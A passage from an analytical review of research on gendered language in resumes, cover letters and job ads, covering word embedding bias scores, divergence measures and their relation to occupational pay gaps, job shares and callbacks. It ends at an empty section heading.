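The sign of the WEAT coefficient is harder to interpret. Under the published formula, a high score means that women's distinctive words lean female and men's lean male. The negative coefficients would then mean that women are scarcer, and worse paid relative to men, in occupations where the two vocabularies are more stereotyped. This reading is plausible, but Minot describes the correlation between WEAT and women's employment share as positive while reporting it as −0.38, so the score may be reversed relative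 to the formula. R² is the same either way, so the finding that WEAT does little to explain the pay gap still holds.

### Specialisation within occupations

Among lawyers, "family", "child" and "divorce" are more common on women's resumes, and "business", "transactions" and "bankruptcy" on men's. These words mostly name branches of law, so divergence here seems to reflect what kind of law people practice more than how they present themselves.

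Software developers' resumes show the same pattern. Minot found that "requirements", "cases" and "tests", which suggest quality assurance work, were more common on women's resumes, while "embedded" and "hardware" were more common on men's. Many of the other contributing words are names of particular tools or products, such as "sccm".

An analysis of topics across all computer and mathematical occupations gives similar evidence. Women hold about 26% of the positions in this group, but only 6% of those whose descriptions centre on network equipment and 13% of those that centre on security threats. They hold 36% of positions in a topic about defects and test cases and 61% in a clerical topic. These figures partly reflect differences between occupations because they cover a whole major group, but they make it plausible that one official job title covers several kinds of work with different gender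 balances.

Minot and colleagues suggest that specialisation may also explain the pay result. They propose, as a theory for future work, that women may need more experience and skills to overcome the pay gap, and that women who have them write distinctive resumes.

The word lists show that women and men specialise differently, which is enough to explain why their resumes diverge, but they don't show that women's specialities pay well. If commercial law pays better than family law, the split among lawyers should widen the pay gap, as should the split among developers if hardware work pays better than testing. Specialisation would produce smaller gaps only if women in the high-divergence occupations moved disproportionately into the better-paid branches. Divergence can't show whether they do, because it is the same whichever group has the better-paid work. Checking would require pay data for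 each speciality, and the official statistics report pay only by occupation.

### Could the divergence result be an artefact?

Measured divergence averages above zero even when there is no difference between the groups. Suppose that women and men in an occupation both use "test" and "hardware" equally often, and a researcher samples two words from each group. One time in eight, one group's words are both "test" and the other's are both "hardware", so the divergence is 1. Half the time, one group has the same word twice and the other has one of each, so the divergence is 0.31. The average over all possible samples is 0.28, though the true value is 0.

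Bigger samples reduce the error, but only slowly for language because so many words are rare. Gerlach and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples of about 100,000 words from the same English word frequencies. The true divergence was zero, but the measured divergence averaged about 0.1. Even for yearly collections of around a billion words from Google's database of word counts, they estimated the error at about 10%. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives a separate error term for each sample, which shrinks as that sample grows. A small sample of women's resumes can therefore inflate the divergence no matter how many men's resumes there are.

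Minot and colleagues describe no correction for this. The effect on their result depends on which occupations have the largest errors. If small samples of women were the main problem, the bias would raise divergence in male-dominated occupations. These tend to have lower pay ratios in the study, so the error would weaken the positive association they found. Rare vocabulary is a bigger concern. Software developers' resumes contain many rare product names, which inflate divergence. If technical occupations generally have such vocabularies and also have smaller pay gaps than most, they could produce a positive association even without gender differences in writing.

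Controlling for the major group partly protects the regressions against this inflation, because it means comparing technical occupations mainly with each other. Including the second divergence measure, between an occupation and the rest of its group, should also account for some of the error, because that measure is prone to the same inflation. The two divergences are closely related, with the other predictors accounting for about 71% of the variation in each. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but so would a real tendency for occupations with unusual vocabularies to contain more specialities.

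Gerlach and colleagues recommend comparing the measured divergence with the divergence between random samples of the same sizes from the combined text. A researcher could apply this check to resumes by repeatedly shuffling the gender labels within each occupation, recomputing the divergence each time, and subtracting the average from the measured divergence. The association with pay would be much more convincing if it remained after this correction.

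Errors in the gender labels have the opposite effect, lowering the measured divergence. The labels are inferred, and Minot and colleagues couldn't check their accuracy. They note that some gender classifiers are less accurate for some racial and ethnic groups. If an occupation has 95 men and five women in every 100 workers, and 5% of each gender are mislabeled, then on average 4.75 men and 4.75 women would be labeled as women. Half of the resumes labeled as women's would then be men's, and the measured divergence would fall sharply. In the study's data, divergence is almost unrelated to women's employment share, which suggests that neither this error nor the small-sample one dominates, unless they cancel out.

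Minot and colleagues tried a second measure, rank-turbulence divergence, which compares words' frequency ranks between groups. Its coefficient in the full model was also positive (0.071, with a standard error of 0.020), so the result doesn't depend on one formula. But the ranks of rare words are noisy in small samples too.

The pay outcome is the median for everyone in the occupation, but the people whose resumes FutureFit AI collected may not be typical of that group, even if the divergence between resumes is measured perfectly. Because the pattern is across occupations, it also gives no individual woman a reason to write a more distinctive resume.

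### What the zero for word scores means

WEAT predicts pay weakly on its own and not at all in the full model. That model controls for women's share of employment, which WEAT predicts well, so the controls may have absorbed any connection between WEAT and pay.

In the published results, women's share alone accounts for 10% of the variation in pay ratios and WEAT alone for 6.3%. Given how strongly the two are correlated, together they should account for roughly 12%, assuming that the single-predictor regressions all cover the same occupations and years. WEAT therefore adds about two percentage points to what women's share explains. Most of its link with pay reflects information that women's share already contains, and the other controls and divergence account for the rest.

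If stereotyped language discourages women from entering an occupation, and their scarcity then lowers their relative pay, controlling for women's share of the occupation removes part of a real effect. If the mix of women and men instead shapes both the wording of resumes and the pay gap, the control rightly removes a spurious correlation. The regressions can't distinguish these two cases, but forecasters don't need to, because women's share is already public.

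The comparison with divergence also puts word scores at some disadvantage. Divergence uses every word in the resumes, weighted by how often each group uses it, while the WEAT uses at most 100 words per occupation. Some of these, such as "gbif" and "linkus" on the developers' list, may have no entry in an embedding trained on news stories. Others will have the wrong sense. In news stories, "cases" are more likely to be legal or medical than a software developer's test cases, and an "embedded" person is often a journalist travelling with soldiers.

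Still, bad measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the same score, with the same gaps and wrong senses, predicted women's share of employment even with all the controls in place. This fits Caliskan and colleagues' finding that the scores of occupation names track women's share. Minot and colleagues have a sensible explanation for the contrast with pay gaps: text from the wider society reflects which jobs people associate with women, but people talk much less about pay gaps within a job. Those gaps are more likely to depend on skills, experience and certificates, which appear on resumes but aren't obviously associated with either gender.

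The study's most reliable result is therefore that, across US occupations, one reasonable per-word score did not help predict the pay ratio beyond employment data and divergence. The claim that divergence goes with smaller pay gaps is less reliable until someone corrects for sample size. Neither result bears directly on automated hiring, since Minot and colleagues tested no screening system and had no callback data. They leave the effect of changing a resume's language on screening and hiring to future work.

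### Earlier versions and a later Chinese study

The project started as a study of hiring bias as much as pay. In the conference abstract *He said, she read*, Minot (2022) promised to show how language differences affect the classification of workers from their resumes. As of April 2026, a co-author's publication page still listed Minot and colleagues' paper only as a preprint.

In the dissertation, Minot describes the WEAT words as the ones contributing most to rank-turbulence divergence, whereas the paper's description uses Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the dissertation's full model, the WEAT coefficient is −0.001, again with a standard error of 0.014, and R² is 0.556 with or without the WEAT score. The results for WEAT alone are identical in the two versions, to the last published digit of the coefficients, standard errors and R², for both pay and employment. Two different sets of words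 would be very unlikely to produce identical results. Probably both versions used the same score and one of the descriptions is wrong, in which case the dissertation doesn't test whether the findings hold for a different choice of words.

The closest study to a replication comes from China. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 6.9 million resumes from recruitment websites in 2014 and 2015 in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*. Their data avoid two of the problems above because applicants stated their own gender and any salary given was specific to the applicant, though it was the salary they hoped for, not what they earned.

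Qu and colleagues also used same-gender comparisons as a baseline when they computed Jensen-Shannon divergence for simple features such as resume length, sentence length and the number of different words. The divergence between women and men was far larger than between two groups of women or two groups of men, so sampling error can't explain it. A neural network predicted applicants' gender from their work summaries with 80% accuracy, or 72% when the women and men were matched on occupation, education and age, compared with 50% for random guessing. Women and men in the same line of work seem to write different resumes, at least in China.

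The two studies agree less on pay. In the Chinese data, women's expected salaries were lower relative to men's in occupations with more women, with a correlation of −0.49. In the US data, the pay ratio was higher in occupations with more women. This may be because expected pay follows different patterns from actual pay, or because the two labour markets differ. Qu and colleagues also found that applicants who used more different words expected higher salaries, though this relationship was weaker in occupations with more women. But they didn't compare divergence with the salary gap occupation by occupation, so only the US data support the most surprising US finding.

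## Word associations, job shares and pay in other population studies

The word score that Minot and colleagues tested predicted women's share of an occupation much better than it predicted their relative pay. Other researchers have found the same link with job shares, sometimes using text from a century ago. There is less research on pay, and most of it uses substitutes for earnings, such as the salaries applicants hope for or employers advertise.

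### Occupation names and women's share of jobs

Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender scores of 50 occupation names with the share of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the scores accounted for 81% of the variation in women's share. Estimating each occupation's share from its score would produce errors about 44% as large as guessing the average every time.

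The choice of occupations probably helped. An embedding has one entry per word, but official job titles are often longer. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the paper, explains that titles such as "chemical engineer" were shortened to "engineer", and that titles with no suitable single word were dropped. The final list includes broad names like "worker" and "specialist" and several jobs widely associated with one gender, such as plumber, nurse and hairdresser. This method gives chemical and civil engineers the same score, even if their shares of women or their pay gaps differ.

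The result doesn't depend on one embedding, since the occupation scores from GloVe and word2vec correlated at 0.88. But *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), which used a different set of gender words, reports a weaker correlation of 0.57 (an R² of 0.32) for 62 single-word occupations in the UK. Occupations close to male words also tended to be close to female words (a correlation of 0.70), so the score depends on a fairly small difference between the two measures of closeness.

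In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) measured the gender bias of occupation words in the Google News embedding. They averaged the male words into one point and the female words into another, then scored each occupation by the difference between its distances from the two points. Across US occupations, the relationship between these scores and women's share of workers had an R² of 0.46. Occupations split evenly between women and men scored close to zero.

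The study then repeated the comparison with embeddings of American text from each decade between 1910 and 1990. The scores tracked women's share of occupations in every decade, and the relationship barely changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female, regardless of the decade.

The trend over time is weaker evidence. Averaged over all occupations, the bias moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s while women's share of those occupations rose. The US pay gap also narrowed, from about 40% in the 1960s to 20% today, according to *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024). Almost anything that changed steadily over the same decades would correlate with the pay gap as average bias does.

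Garg and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect who does a job or who people think does it. They used online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The ratings alone had an R² of 0.66 with the embedding scores, compared with 0.41 for women's actual share of jobs in each occupation. With both in the same regression, only the ratings remained statistically significant.

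So the scores mainly measure stereotypes. This supports Minot and colleagues' explanation for their result, that people associate jobs with women or men but seldom talk about pay gaps within a job.

### Gender gaps across countries and US states

A culture's language might still reflect how well it pays women overall. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training a separate embedding on English-language tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.).

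They scored themed sets of words, such as "parliament" and "vote" for government or "dangerous" and "toxic" for threat, rather than occupation names. Each set's score is the average position of its words on a line from male to female words. They compared these scores with 18 gender gaps across countries and five across US regions. The table shows the best-predicting set for some of these gaps.

| Outcome for women | Best-predicting words | R² | Outcome when the words lean female |
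|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries** | | | |
| Ministerial positions | Government | 0.25 | Better |
| Healthy life expectancy | Illness | 0.31 | Worse |
| Economic participation index | Community | 0.33 | Worse |
| Professional and technical jobs | Workplace | 0.27 | Better |
| Wage equality | Illness | 0.04 | Better |
| **US regions** | | | |
| Seats in state legislatures | Crime | 0.42 | Worse |
| Share of the workforce | Unintelligence | 0.30 | Worse |
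| Pay relative to men's | Threat | 0.51 | Worse |

Across countries, word scores are related to some economic gaps about as strongly as to political and health gaps. For example, the relationship is about as strong for women working in professional jobs as for women becoming ministers. Wage equality is an exception, since none of the nine word sets shown for countries had an R² above 0.04, and one of four sets of randomly chosen words reached 0.05. However, the wage measure comes from a survey, and noise in the survey could hide a real relationship.

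The US pay result is the strongest link between word scores and pay in any of these studies, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. Friedman and colleagues report results for nine themed word sets against five gaps, which gives 45 chances to find a high figure. They also used 20% of the places to select the words within each set, then calculated R² on all the places, including that 20%.

The results also depend on the choice of algorithm. In a comparison that used every region to select the words, the R² for threat words and pay was 0.61 with the researchers' preferred version of word2vec but 0.30 with GloVe. They used the combination with the highest figures for their other experiments. The random sets never exceeded 0.06 for pay, so the association may well be real, but 0.51 is probably too high.

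Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance in cultures where masculinity feels threatened, but their correlations could also reflect ordinary differences between states. Women earned 69.9 cents for each dollar men earned in Utah and 91.2 cents in Vermont, and the states differ in many ways besides the gender associations of danger words in their residents' tweets. A statewide pay gap also differs from the pay ratio within an occupation because it partly reflects which jobs women hold.

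### Expected salaries in Chinese resumes

Studies of individual applicants avoid some of these problems. Qu and colleagues trained a neural network to guess applicants' gender from Chinese resumes, and it was less accurate for more educated applicants. It was most accurate on social media posts, less accurate on resumes and least accurate on scientific abstracts, which suggests that formal writing conventions hide some of the differences between men's and women's writing.

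Qu and colleagues studied pay using the 3.5 million resumes that had the necessary data, and measured language skill by the number of different words in each resume. This measure is crude because an applicant with a long career has more to describe, and so uses more words and expects more money. The regressions control for age, education, gender, local income and women's share of the occupation, but not for resume length.

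The coefficients appear to be per standard deviation, since otherwise each extra year of age would raise expected pay by about 18%. If so, in occupations with an average share of women, both women and men with one standard deviation more vocabulary have an expected salary about 13% higher. Where women's share is one standard deviation above average, this difference falls to about 10% for women and hardly changes for men.

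Qu and colleagues write that the link gets stronger for men in female-dominated occupations, but the coefficient in their table is −0.006, which would make it slightly weaker. Either the sign or their description must be wrong. The error matters little because an effect of 0.006 is tiny in either direction. With millions of resumes, even tiny effects are statistically significant.

None of this work tests a per-word bias score. Qu and colleagues listed the words closest to "women" (including "art" and "infant") and "men" (including "car" and "document") in their embedding, but their salary regressions use vocabulary size instead.

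Zhang and Zheng (2019), in *Gender differences in self-view and desired salaries*, studied about 20,600 resumes from a large Chinese recruitment site. They counted 24 common words that applicants used to describe themselves. Women wanted salaries roughly 20% lower than men with similar education, experience, industry and local living costs. Also controlling for the word counts and the length of the self-description reduced that gap by only about a tenth.

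"Conscientious" appeared in 41% of women's self-descriptions and 28% of men's, and applicants who used it gave a desired salary about 8% lower. "Team" was slightly more common among men, and applicants who used it gave a desired salary about 6% higher. Advising women to delete "conscientious" would be rash, because applicants with impressive results to list may have less need to describe their character.

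### From the salary requested to the salary offered

Roussille tested whether employers take candidates' expected salaries into account, using Hired.com, a US recruitment platform mainly for engineers. Candidates post a profile with the salary they want (the ask). Companies then send interview requests that include a salary (the bid) before they have spoken to the candidate. The platform also records the final offer if there is one.

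The data cover about 114,000 candidates, 464,000 bids and 7,582 final offers. Women asked for 6.6% less than men overall and 2.9% less (about $3,830 a year) than men with comparable résumés. Companies' bids to women were 2.2% lower than to comparable men, and final offers were 1.4% lower. When Roussille controlled for the salary candidates asked for, the gap in bids disappeared, along with nearly all of the gap in final offers.

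This could still be a coincidence if women who asked for less also differed in ways that companies could see and Roussille couldn't. A change to the website provided a better test. Until mid-2018, candidates typed their ask into an empty box. The platform then began pre-filling the box for San Francisco software engineers with the median bid that similar candidates had received. Women raised their asks, and the gaps in asks, bids and final offers fell to about zero. Women didn't receive fewer bids or offers as a result.

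The experiment changed one number on the profile but not the description of the candidate's experience. Hired.com profiles also consist largely of standard fields such as job title, skills and education, which leave little room for women and men to write differently. Evidently, a pay gap can arise and close almost independently of wording.

However, Hired.com is an unusual market because companies saw each candidate's desired salary before making a bid, and 77% of bids matched it exactly. In a 2019 survey that Roussille cites, 55% of US workers earning above $68,000 said a recruiter had asked for their desired salary, presumably often at a later stage. Tadjfar and Wang, economists at MIT, argue that changes in workers' behaviour can't close the gap across a whole market. In their model, a few discriminatory firms lead every firm to offer women less, because each firm expects a woman's other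 offers to be low. In an experiment with recruiters, they found that firms do expect each other to make women low offers.

Applicants in the two Chinese studies entered their expected salaries on recruitment sites, so these figures resemble Roussille's asks more than private expectations. A candidate may state a different figure to an employer than to a researcher. Candidates on Hired.com accepted 49% of interview requests whose bid was below their ask, so "expected" is a misleading word for those figures too. If Chinese employers respond to stated salaries as companies on Hired.com did, the gaps in the resumes would carry over into pay, but neither Chinese study observed offers.

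### Word scores learned from job ads

Wording can also affect pay before anyone applies, by steering women and men towards different jobs. *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2025) examines this using 157,888 ads on an Indian job site and the 6.45 million applications they received. About 8% of the ads openly requested a man or a woman. Such requests are rare in US data, but Indian law on them is ambiguous and poorly enforced.

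Chaturvedi and colleagues used these ads to train a classifier, which the working paper *Words Matter* (2022) describes in detail. The classifier learned to predict from an ad's title and description whether the employer wanted a woman, a man or stated no preference. They then ran it on the other 92% of ads. It gave each ad a femaleness score and a maleness score between 0 and 1, based on how closely the text resembled ads that requested women or men.

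The scores can differ between ads with the same job title. An ad for a "business development executive" scored high on femaleness if it mentioned working from home or restarting a career, and high on maleness if it mentioned travel or night shifts. A score based on the job title alone would be the same for both ads.

The researchers scored individual words with LIME, an algorithm that estimates how much each word in a text contributed to a classifier's decision. For each ad, they subtracted a word's contribution to "wants a man" from its contribution to "wants a woman", then took the median across ads. Female-leaning words included "pedicure", "ledger" and "pleasant", and male-leaning ones included "mysql", "negotiating" and words for night and weekend work.

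Ads with more feminine wording advertised lower pay. Among ads that stated no gender preference, a one standard deviation increase in femaleness was associated with a wage about 5% lower, even for the same occupation, state, education and experience. An increase from 0 to 1 in maleness was also associated with lower pay, by about 13%, compared with 23% for femaleness. The usual bias score would not show this because it uses a single scale from male to female. If pay is highest in the middle of that scale and falls towards both ends, fitting a straight line can make the relationship look much weaker than it is.

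Chaturvedi and colleagues then asked how much of the difference in advertised pay between women's and men's applications the wording could explain. They first reweighted the female applicants to match the men in education, age and home state, but women still applied to jobs advertising 3.5% lower pay than the jobs men applied to. They then reweighted the women's applications again to match the men's mix of jobs, adding one job characteristic at a time.

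| Jobs matched on | Share of the 3.5% gap explained |
|---|---|
| Occupation and state | 45% |
| Occupation, state and stated gender requests | 52% |
| Occupation, state, stated requests and wording | 62% |

The 17% in the paper's abstract is the difference between the first and last rows, so it combines 7 percentage points from employers openly requesting men or women with 10 from wording. Among ads with no stated preference, which give a cleaner figure, the gap was 3.0%, and wording explained 11% of it, or about a third of a percentage point of pay. The method can't show that the wording caused anyone to apply. Women with children might avoid night shifts however an employer describes them, and the data don't record who has children.

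### Why scores trained on job ads may predict better

Scores learned from job ads have clear advantages over scores from a general embedding. They are based on employers' own preferences about applicants, which relate much more closely to hiring than the way journalists write about women. They also reflect what words mean in job ads. For example, "ledger" was typical of accounting jobs on this site for which employers requested women, though few people would call it a feminine word.

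The classifier was trained without the wage data, so the link between its scores and pay isn't built in. The scores therefore meet Jacobs and Wallach's condition for predictive validity, which scores from a classifier trained on pay gaps would fail.

The results for different kinds of words suggest where general scores might be inaccurate. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared how strongly each word signalled that an employer wanted a woman with how strongly it was associated with a larger share of female applicants. The two rankings agreed fairly well for words about flexibility (a correlation of 0.50) and less well for technical skills (0.23). There was almost no correlation for soft skills (0.03) and a slightly negative one for personality (−0.12). "Pleasant", "smile" and "punctual" signalled that the employer wanted a woman but were associated with fewer female applicants.

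Personality words reflect some of the most obvious gender stereotypes, so a general embedding is likely to give them strong scores. Words about working hours have less to do with how people talk about women and men, but they had the largest link with advertised pay. When wording about flexibility was one standard deviation more male-leaning, advertised pay was 1.8% higher and the female share of applicants was 0.6 percentage points lower.

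The main objection to calling the learned scores a measure of gender bias is that they can predict pay by detecting working conditions that happen to differ by gender. "Night shift" predicts higher pay at least partly because employers have to pay more for night work, and removing the words from an ad would not remove the night shifts. The scores also may not apply to other labor markets, since they reflect the preferences of Indian employers recruiting mostly young graduates. Running a general embedding score on the same ads would show how much the special training helps.

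### What job shares, expected pay and advertised pay leave out

The figures for job shares and pay measure different things, so they look further apart than they are. The R² of 0.81 measures how well scores account for differences between 50 occupations. The tenth of the salary gap in Zhang and Zheng's data and the 11% in the Indian ads are each a share of the difference between women's and men's averages. A word score could explain most of a small average gap but barely help predict any one person's salary.

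The outcome measures also miss different kinds of unequal pay. An advertised wage is the same for every applicant, so the Indian gap comes entirely from differences in which jobs women and men apply for. The study would find no gap at an employer who attracts both equally but pays the women less. Expected salaries vary between applicants for the same job, but they measure what applicants request, so they would not reveal a firm that pays women less than they asked for.

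The overall pay gap depends partly on which jobs women hold, so women's share of each occupation could help predict it, even though that share contains no pay information. In the Indian data, occupation and location explained far more of the gap than wording did. A general word score that tracks job shares might therefore predict an overall gap reasonably well but fail to predict gaps within an occupation, where an employer compares one applicant with another.

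## Resume language and employers' decisions

Women and men who apply for the same job usually come from similar occupations, so a score that separates nurses from engineers does little to tell them apart. Their resumes still differ in other ways. Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much they differ in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), using 709,000 resumes sent to eight US IT firms. The firms' records include each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the applicant got a callback. Minot and colleagues had only inferred gender and no callback data.

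### Guessing gender from a resume

Parasurama and Sedoc first matched men's resumes with similar women's resumes. They required the same degree and field of study, and at most two years' difference in experience. They also averaged the embeddings of each resume's job-related keywords, such as skills and job titles, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two averages. If several women qualified as a match for a man, they chose the closest, and they used each woman only once. This gave them 174,000 pairs. Averages over many words tend to be similar, so 0.7 may be a lenient threshold.

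They then trained classifiers to guess the applicant's gender and tested them on resumes kept out of the training data. They measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a woman wrote each resume, giving two women's resumes 0.9 and 0.4 and two men's 0.6 and 0.2. The woman's resume gets the higher number in three of the four possible woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0.75 doesn't mean that the classifier is right 75% of the time, so these figures aren't comparable with the accuracies that Qu and colleagues reported for Chinese resumes.

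The table shows the results as Parasurama and Sedoc removed more and more of the text. The last column compares only people who applied to the same job posting.

| Resumes | Classifier | AUROC | AUROC within a posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched, full text | Word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Matched, full text | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, emails and links removed | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
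| Gendered words also removed | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Hobbies also removed | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Same stripped text | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Same stripped text | Word2vec embeddings | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Same stripped text | Debiased word2vec embeddings | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The word-count classifier gives each word a weight and ignores word order. BigBird, a transformer designed for long documents, is a neural network that interprets each word using the words around it. On the same stripped text, it regained most of the accuracy lost to the deletions. A firm that anonymises its resumes may therefore gain little from doing so if it then buys more capable screening software.

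The last two rows are the most relevant to bias scores. In these, the classifier used Google's word2vec embeddings, first in their original form and then after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. Debiasing lowered the AUROC by 0.01, which is about 6% of the original embeddings' advantage over guessing. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that a classifier could still sort debiased words by gender, and these results show that a classifier can still sort the writers by gender too. The original embeddings did worse than plain word counts (0.68 compared with 0.75), so switching from word counts to embeddings hid far more about gender than debiasing did.

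Parasurama and Sedoc didn't run a screening model on the debiased embeddings. They expect debiasing to help when software ranks resumes by similarity to a job description with masculine wording. It is unlikely to help when the software learns from a biased recruiter's decisions, because hobbies and writing style can stand in for gender.

### Words that predict gender without sounding gendered

To find which words revealed applicants' gender, Parasurama and Sedoc used SHAP values, which estimate how much each word changes a classifier's prediction for a given resume. Many of the strongest words name places and organisations. "Eagle" and "scout" predict men, presumably because of Eagle Scout, the highest rank in what used to be the Boy Scouts of America. "Grace" and "hopper" predict women, and a large conference for women in computing is named after the computer scientist Grace Hopper. "Wellesley",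 the name of a women's college, also predicts women. The researchers had deleted "fraternity" and "sorority" but not the Greek letters in the societies' names. "Psi", "chi" and "tau" predict men, and "gamma", "omega" and "zeta" predict women.

A general embedding is unlikely to score such words correctly, because in most text "eagle" refers to a bird and "tau" to a letter or a particle.

"Married" is the verb that best predicts that a resume's author is a man, and references to parenthood are also among the best predictors. In an interview with Emory Goizueta Business School, *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes* (2024), Parasurama explains that an algorithm would probably class "married" as feminine in most contexts. Men use it more on resumes because mentioning a family tends to help men and hurt women. A bias score would therefore point to the wrong gender for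 resumes, even if it accurately reflected how people use the word elsewhere.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2022), in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, report that this mismatch holds across words, with a low correlation between a word's ability to predict an applicant's gender and the gender direction. Their one-page abstract gives no figure, so it's unclear whether "low" means 0.1 or 0.3. There is some overlap. "Secretarial", "receptionist" and "collaboratively" predict women, while "sergeant", "mechanical" and "aggressively" predict men, much as a stereotype would suggest.

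The deletions also missed some gendered words. The researchers' list of 29 gendered words included "mother" but not "mom", and "him" but not "his". It also left out "brother", "actress" and "lady", and "ballet" remained after hobbies were removed. Some of BigBird's success therefore comes from openly gendered words that an employer could easily delete. But the word-count classifier had the same words and reached only 0.75, so these words can't explain BigBird's advantage over it.

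The words that predict gender may match stereotypes better in a sample that mixes occupations. *Navigating Gender Bias in Resumes*, a Utrecht University thesis, examined more than 1,700 resumes from male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations. "Assist" and "care" were among the best predictors that a resume belonged to a woman, and "manager" and "engineering" that it belonged to a man. These words partly reflect which jobs people hold, which bias scores track well. Matching removes most of that information from Parasurama and Sedoc's sample, and the words that still predict gender often name a club or a college.

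Language models may remove some of the differences in style. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) examined German résumés that several families of language models had generated for male and female names. The men's and women's résumés differed little in length or in their counts of agentic words, which concern assertiveness and ambition, and communal words, which concern warmth and cooperation. However, these counts don't detect details that suggest gender, such as being an Eagle Scout, and real applicants will presumably keep listing their clubs and colleges.

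### How much text has to go

Parasurama and Sedoc also deleted the most predictive words in bulk. BigBird's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 without the top 1,000 words, to 0.72 without the top 10,000, and to 0.54, close to guessing, without the top 40,000. They didn't retrain BigBird after each deletion, so it still depended on words that were no longer there. A classifier trained on the shortened resumes might find other cues, so the drop to 0.54 probably overstates how effective the deletions were.

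They then tested how the deletions affected screening. A second BigBird model predicted callbacks from a resume and the main details of the job. Its performance worsened only after the AUROC for predicting gender had fallen to about 0.7. Once the deletions had hidden gender almost completely, the screening model was useless.

But an employer doesn't have to hide gender to treat women and men equally. A screening model may be able to tell the two groups apart and still give them the same average rating, as the screener with weights (1, −1) did in the earlier illustration. Parasurama's *Research*, a web page of project summaries, describes preliminary results from another project with Sedoc that are consistent with this. Parasurama and Sedoc tested deleting gender-predictive features and training a screening model to predict callbacks well but gender badly. They report that these methods can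 eliminate bias with little loss of accuracy, and that removing names alone hardly reduces bias.

### Callbacks for women with masculine resumes

A classifier's ability to guess gender from resumes shows that men's and women's resumes differ, but not that employers respond to the difference. Parasurama, Sedoc and Ghose (2022) used hiring records from technology firms to test whether employers do respond, in *Gendered Information in Resumes and Hiring Bias*. They trained a neural network to predict gender from anonymised resumes and compared its predictions with applicants' self-reported gender. A woman's resume rated 70% likely to be a man's is more "gender-incongruent" than one rated 20% likely.

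Women with more masculine resumes were less likely to get a callback, after controlling for job-relevant characteristics. The study's summary doesn't include the size of this penalty or a corresponding result for men with feminine resumes.

"Masculine" here means whatever appears more often in men's resumes, including the word "married". Suppose a woman mentions that she is married and an employer rejects her because he expects her to have children. The network would classify the word as masculine, and the study would record a penalty for masculinity, though the employer's reason was nearly the opposite. Controls for skills and experience don't solve this problem. It would help to show how much each word contributes to the callback penalty, and not only to the gender prediction.

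Parasurama and colleagues also found that dictionary methods underestimate the penalty. These methods count words from fixed lists, usually with a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). One likely reason is measurement error. If only half of the variation in a dictionary score reflects how masculine the resumes really are, and the rest is noise, a true difference of four percentage points will look like two. The network may also detect things that employers care about for other reasons, such as marriage, in which case its larger estimate partly reflects those things.

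### Cover letters and feminine words

Dictionary methods can still find an effect. In *Covering in Cover Letters*, He and Kang (2021) counted masculine words such as "assertive" and feminine words such as "compassionate" separately, so they could tell whether employers were reacting to more words of one kind or fewer of the other.

The first study surveyed 257 online workers, who supplied a cover letter from the past year and said whether they had got the job. For women, each extra percentage point of feminine words multiplied the odds of success by 1.45. The estimate for men was in the opposite direction (0.73) but was not statistically significant. The outcome was self-reported, and the jobs varied widely.

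The next sample was more uniform, with 1,215 applications to one Canadian MBA programme, 30% of them from women. Applicants described themselves in three to five words, and the admissions staff knew their gender. Each additional feminine word multiplied a woman's odds of an interview by 1.69 and a man's by 0.67. If an applicant would otherwise have had a 50% chance, one more feminine word raised it to about 63% for a woman and lowered it to about 40% for a man. The figures control for grades and test scores, but He and Kang had no data on work experience. The effect of masculine words did not differ significantly between women and men.

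To test the effect more directly, He and Kang asked 402 students to revise their own cover letters for one of three advertised jobs. They showed some of the letters to 360 people in the UK with hiring experience. Each evaluator read four letters, two with women's names and two with men's, and in each pair one letter had more feminine words than the other. Evaluators rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to hire each applicant.

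| | More feminine words | Fewer feminine words |
|---|---|---|
| Women, likelihood of hiring | 4.63 | 4.15 |
| Women, likeability | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Women, competence | 4.90 | 4.52 |
| Men, likeability | 4.41 | 4.18 |

For men, the difference in hiring ratings was about 0.1 and not significant. He and Kang argue that people expect women to be warm and like them less when they don't seem warm. The pattern didn't differ significantly across the IT, sales and administrative jobs.

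The letters are the weak point of this experiment. He and Kang selected real letters for their share of feminine words, with only two to five for each combination of job, gender and wording. A few especially good letters in the feminine group could have produced much of the result, and the higher competence ratings are consistent with that. Adding evaluators wouldn't help, because they would read the same letters. A cleaner test would change only the feminine words in one letter and show both versions under both women's and men's names.

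Female students who applied for the IT job used fewer feminine words in their revisions (1.31% of the text) than those who applied for the administrative job (1.56%), and they expected more discrimination. Men's wording hardly changed. The Utrecht thesis similarly found that women in male-dominated occupations wrote their resumes in a less typically feminine way.

This might help explain the odd result in the US pay data, where occupations with more similar resumes had larger pay gaps. If women write more like men where they expect worse treatment, similar wording could be a sign of unequal treatment. But the change in He and Kang's experiment was only about one word in 400, so it could explain very little of the difference between women's and men's resumes unless women also change much else.

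### Why one scale misses the effect

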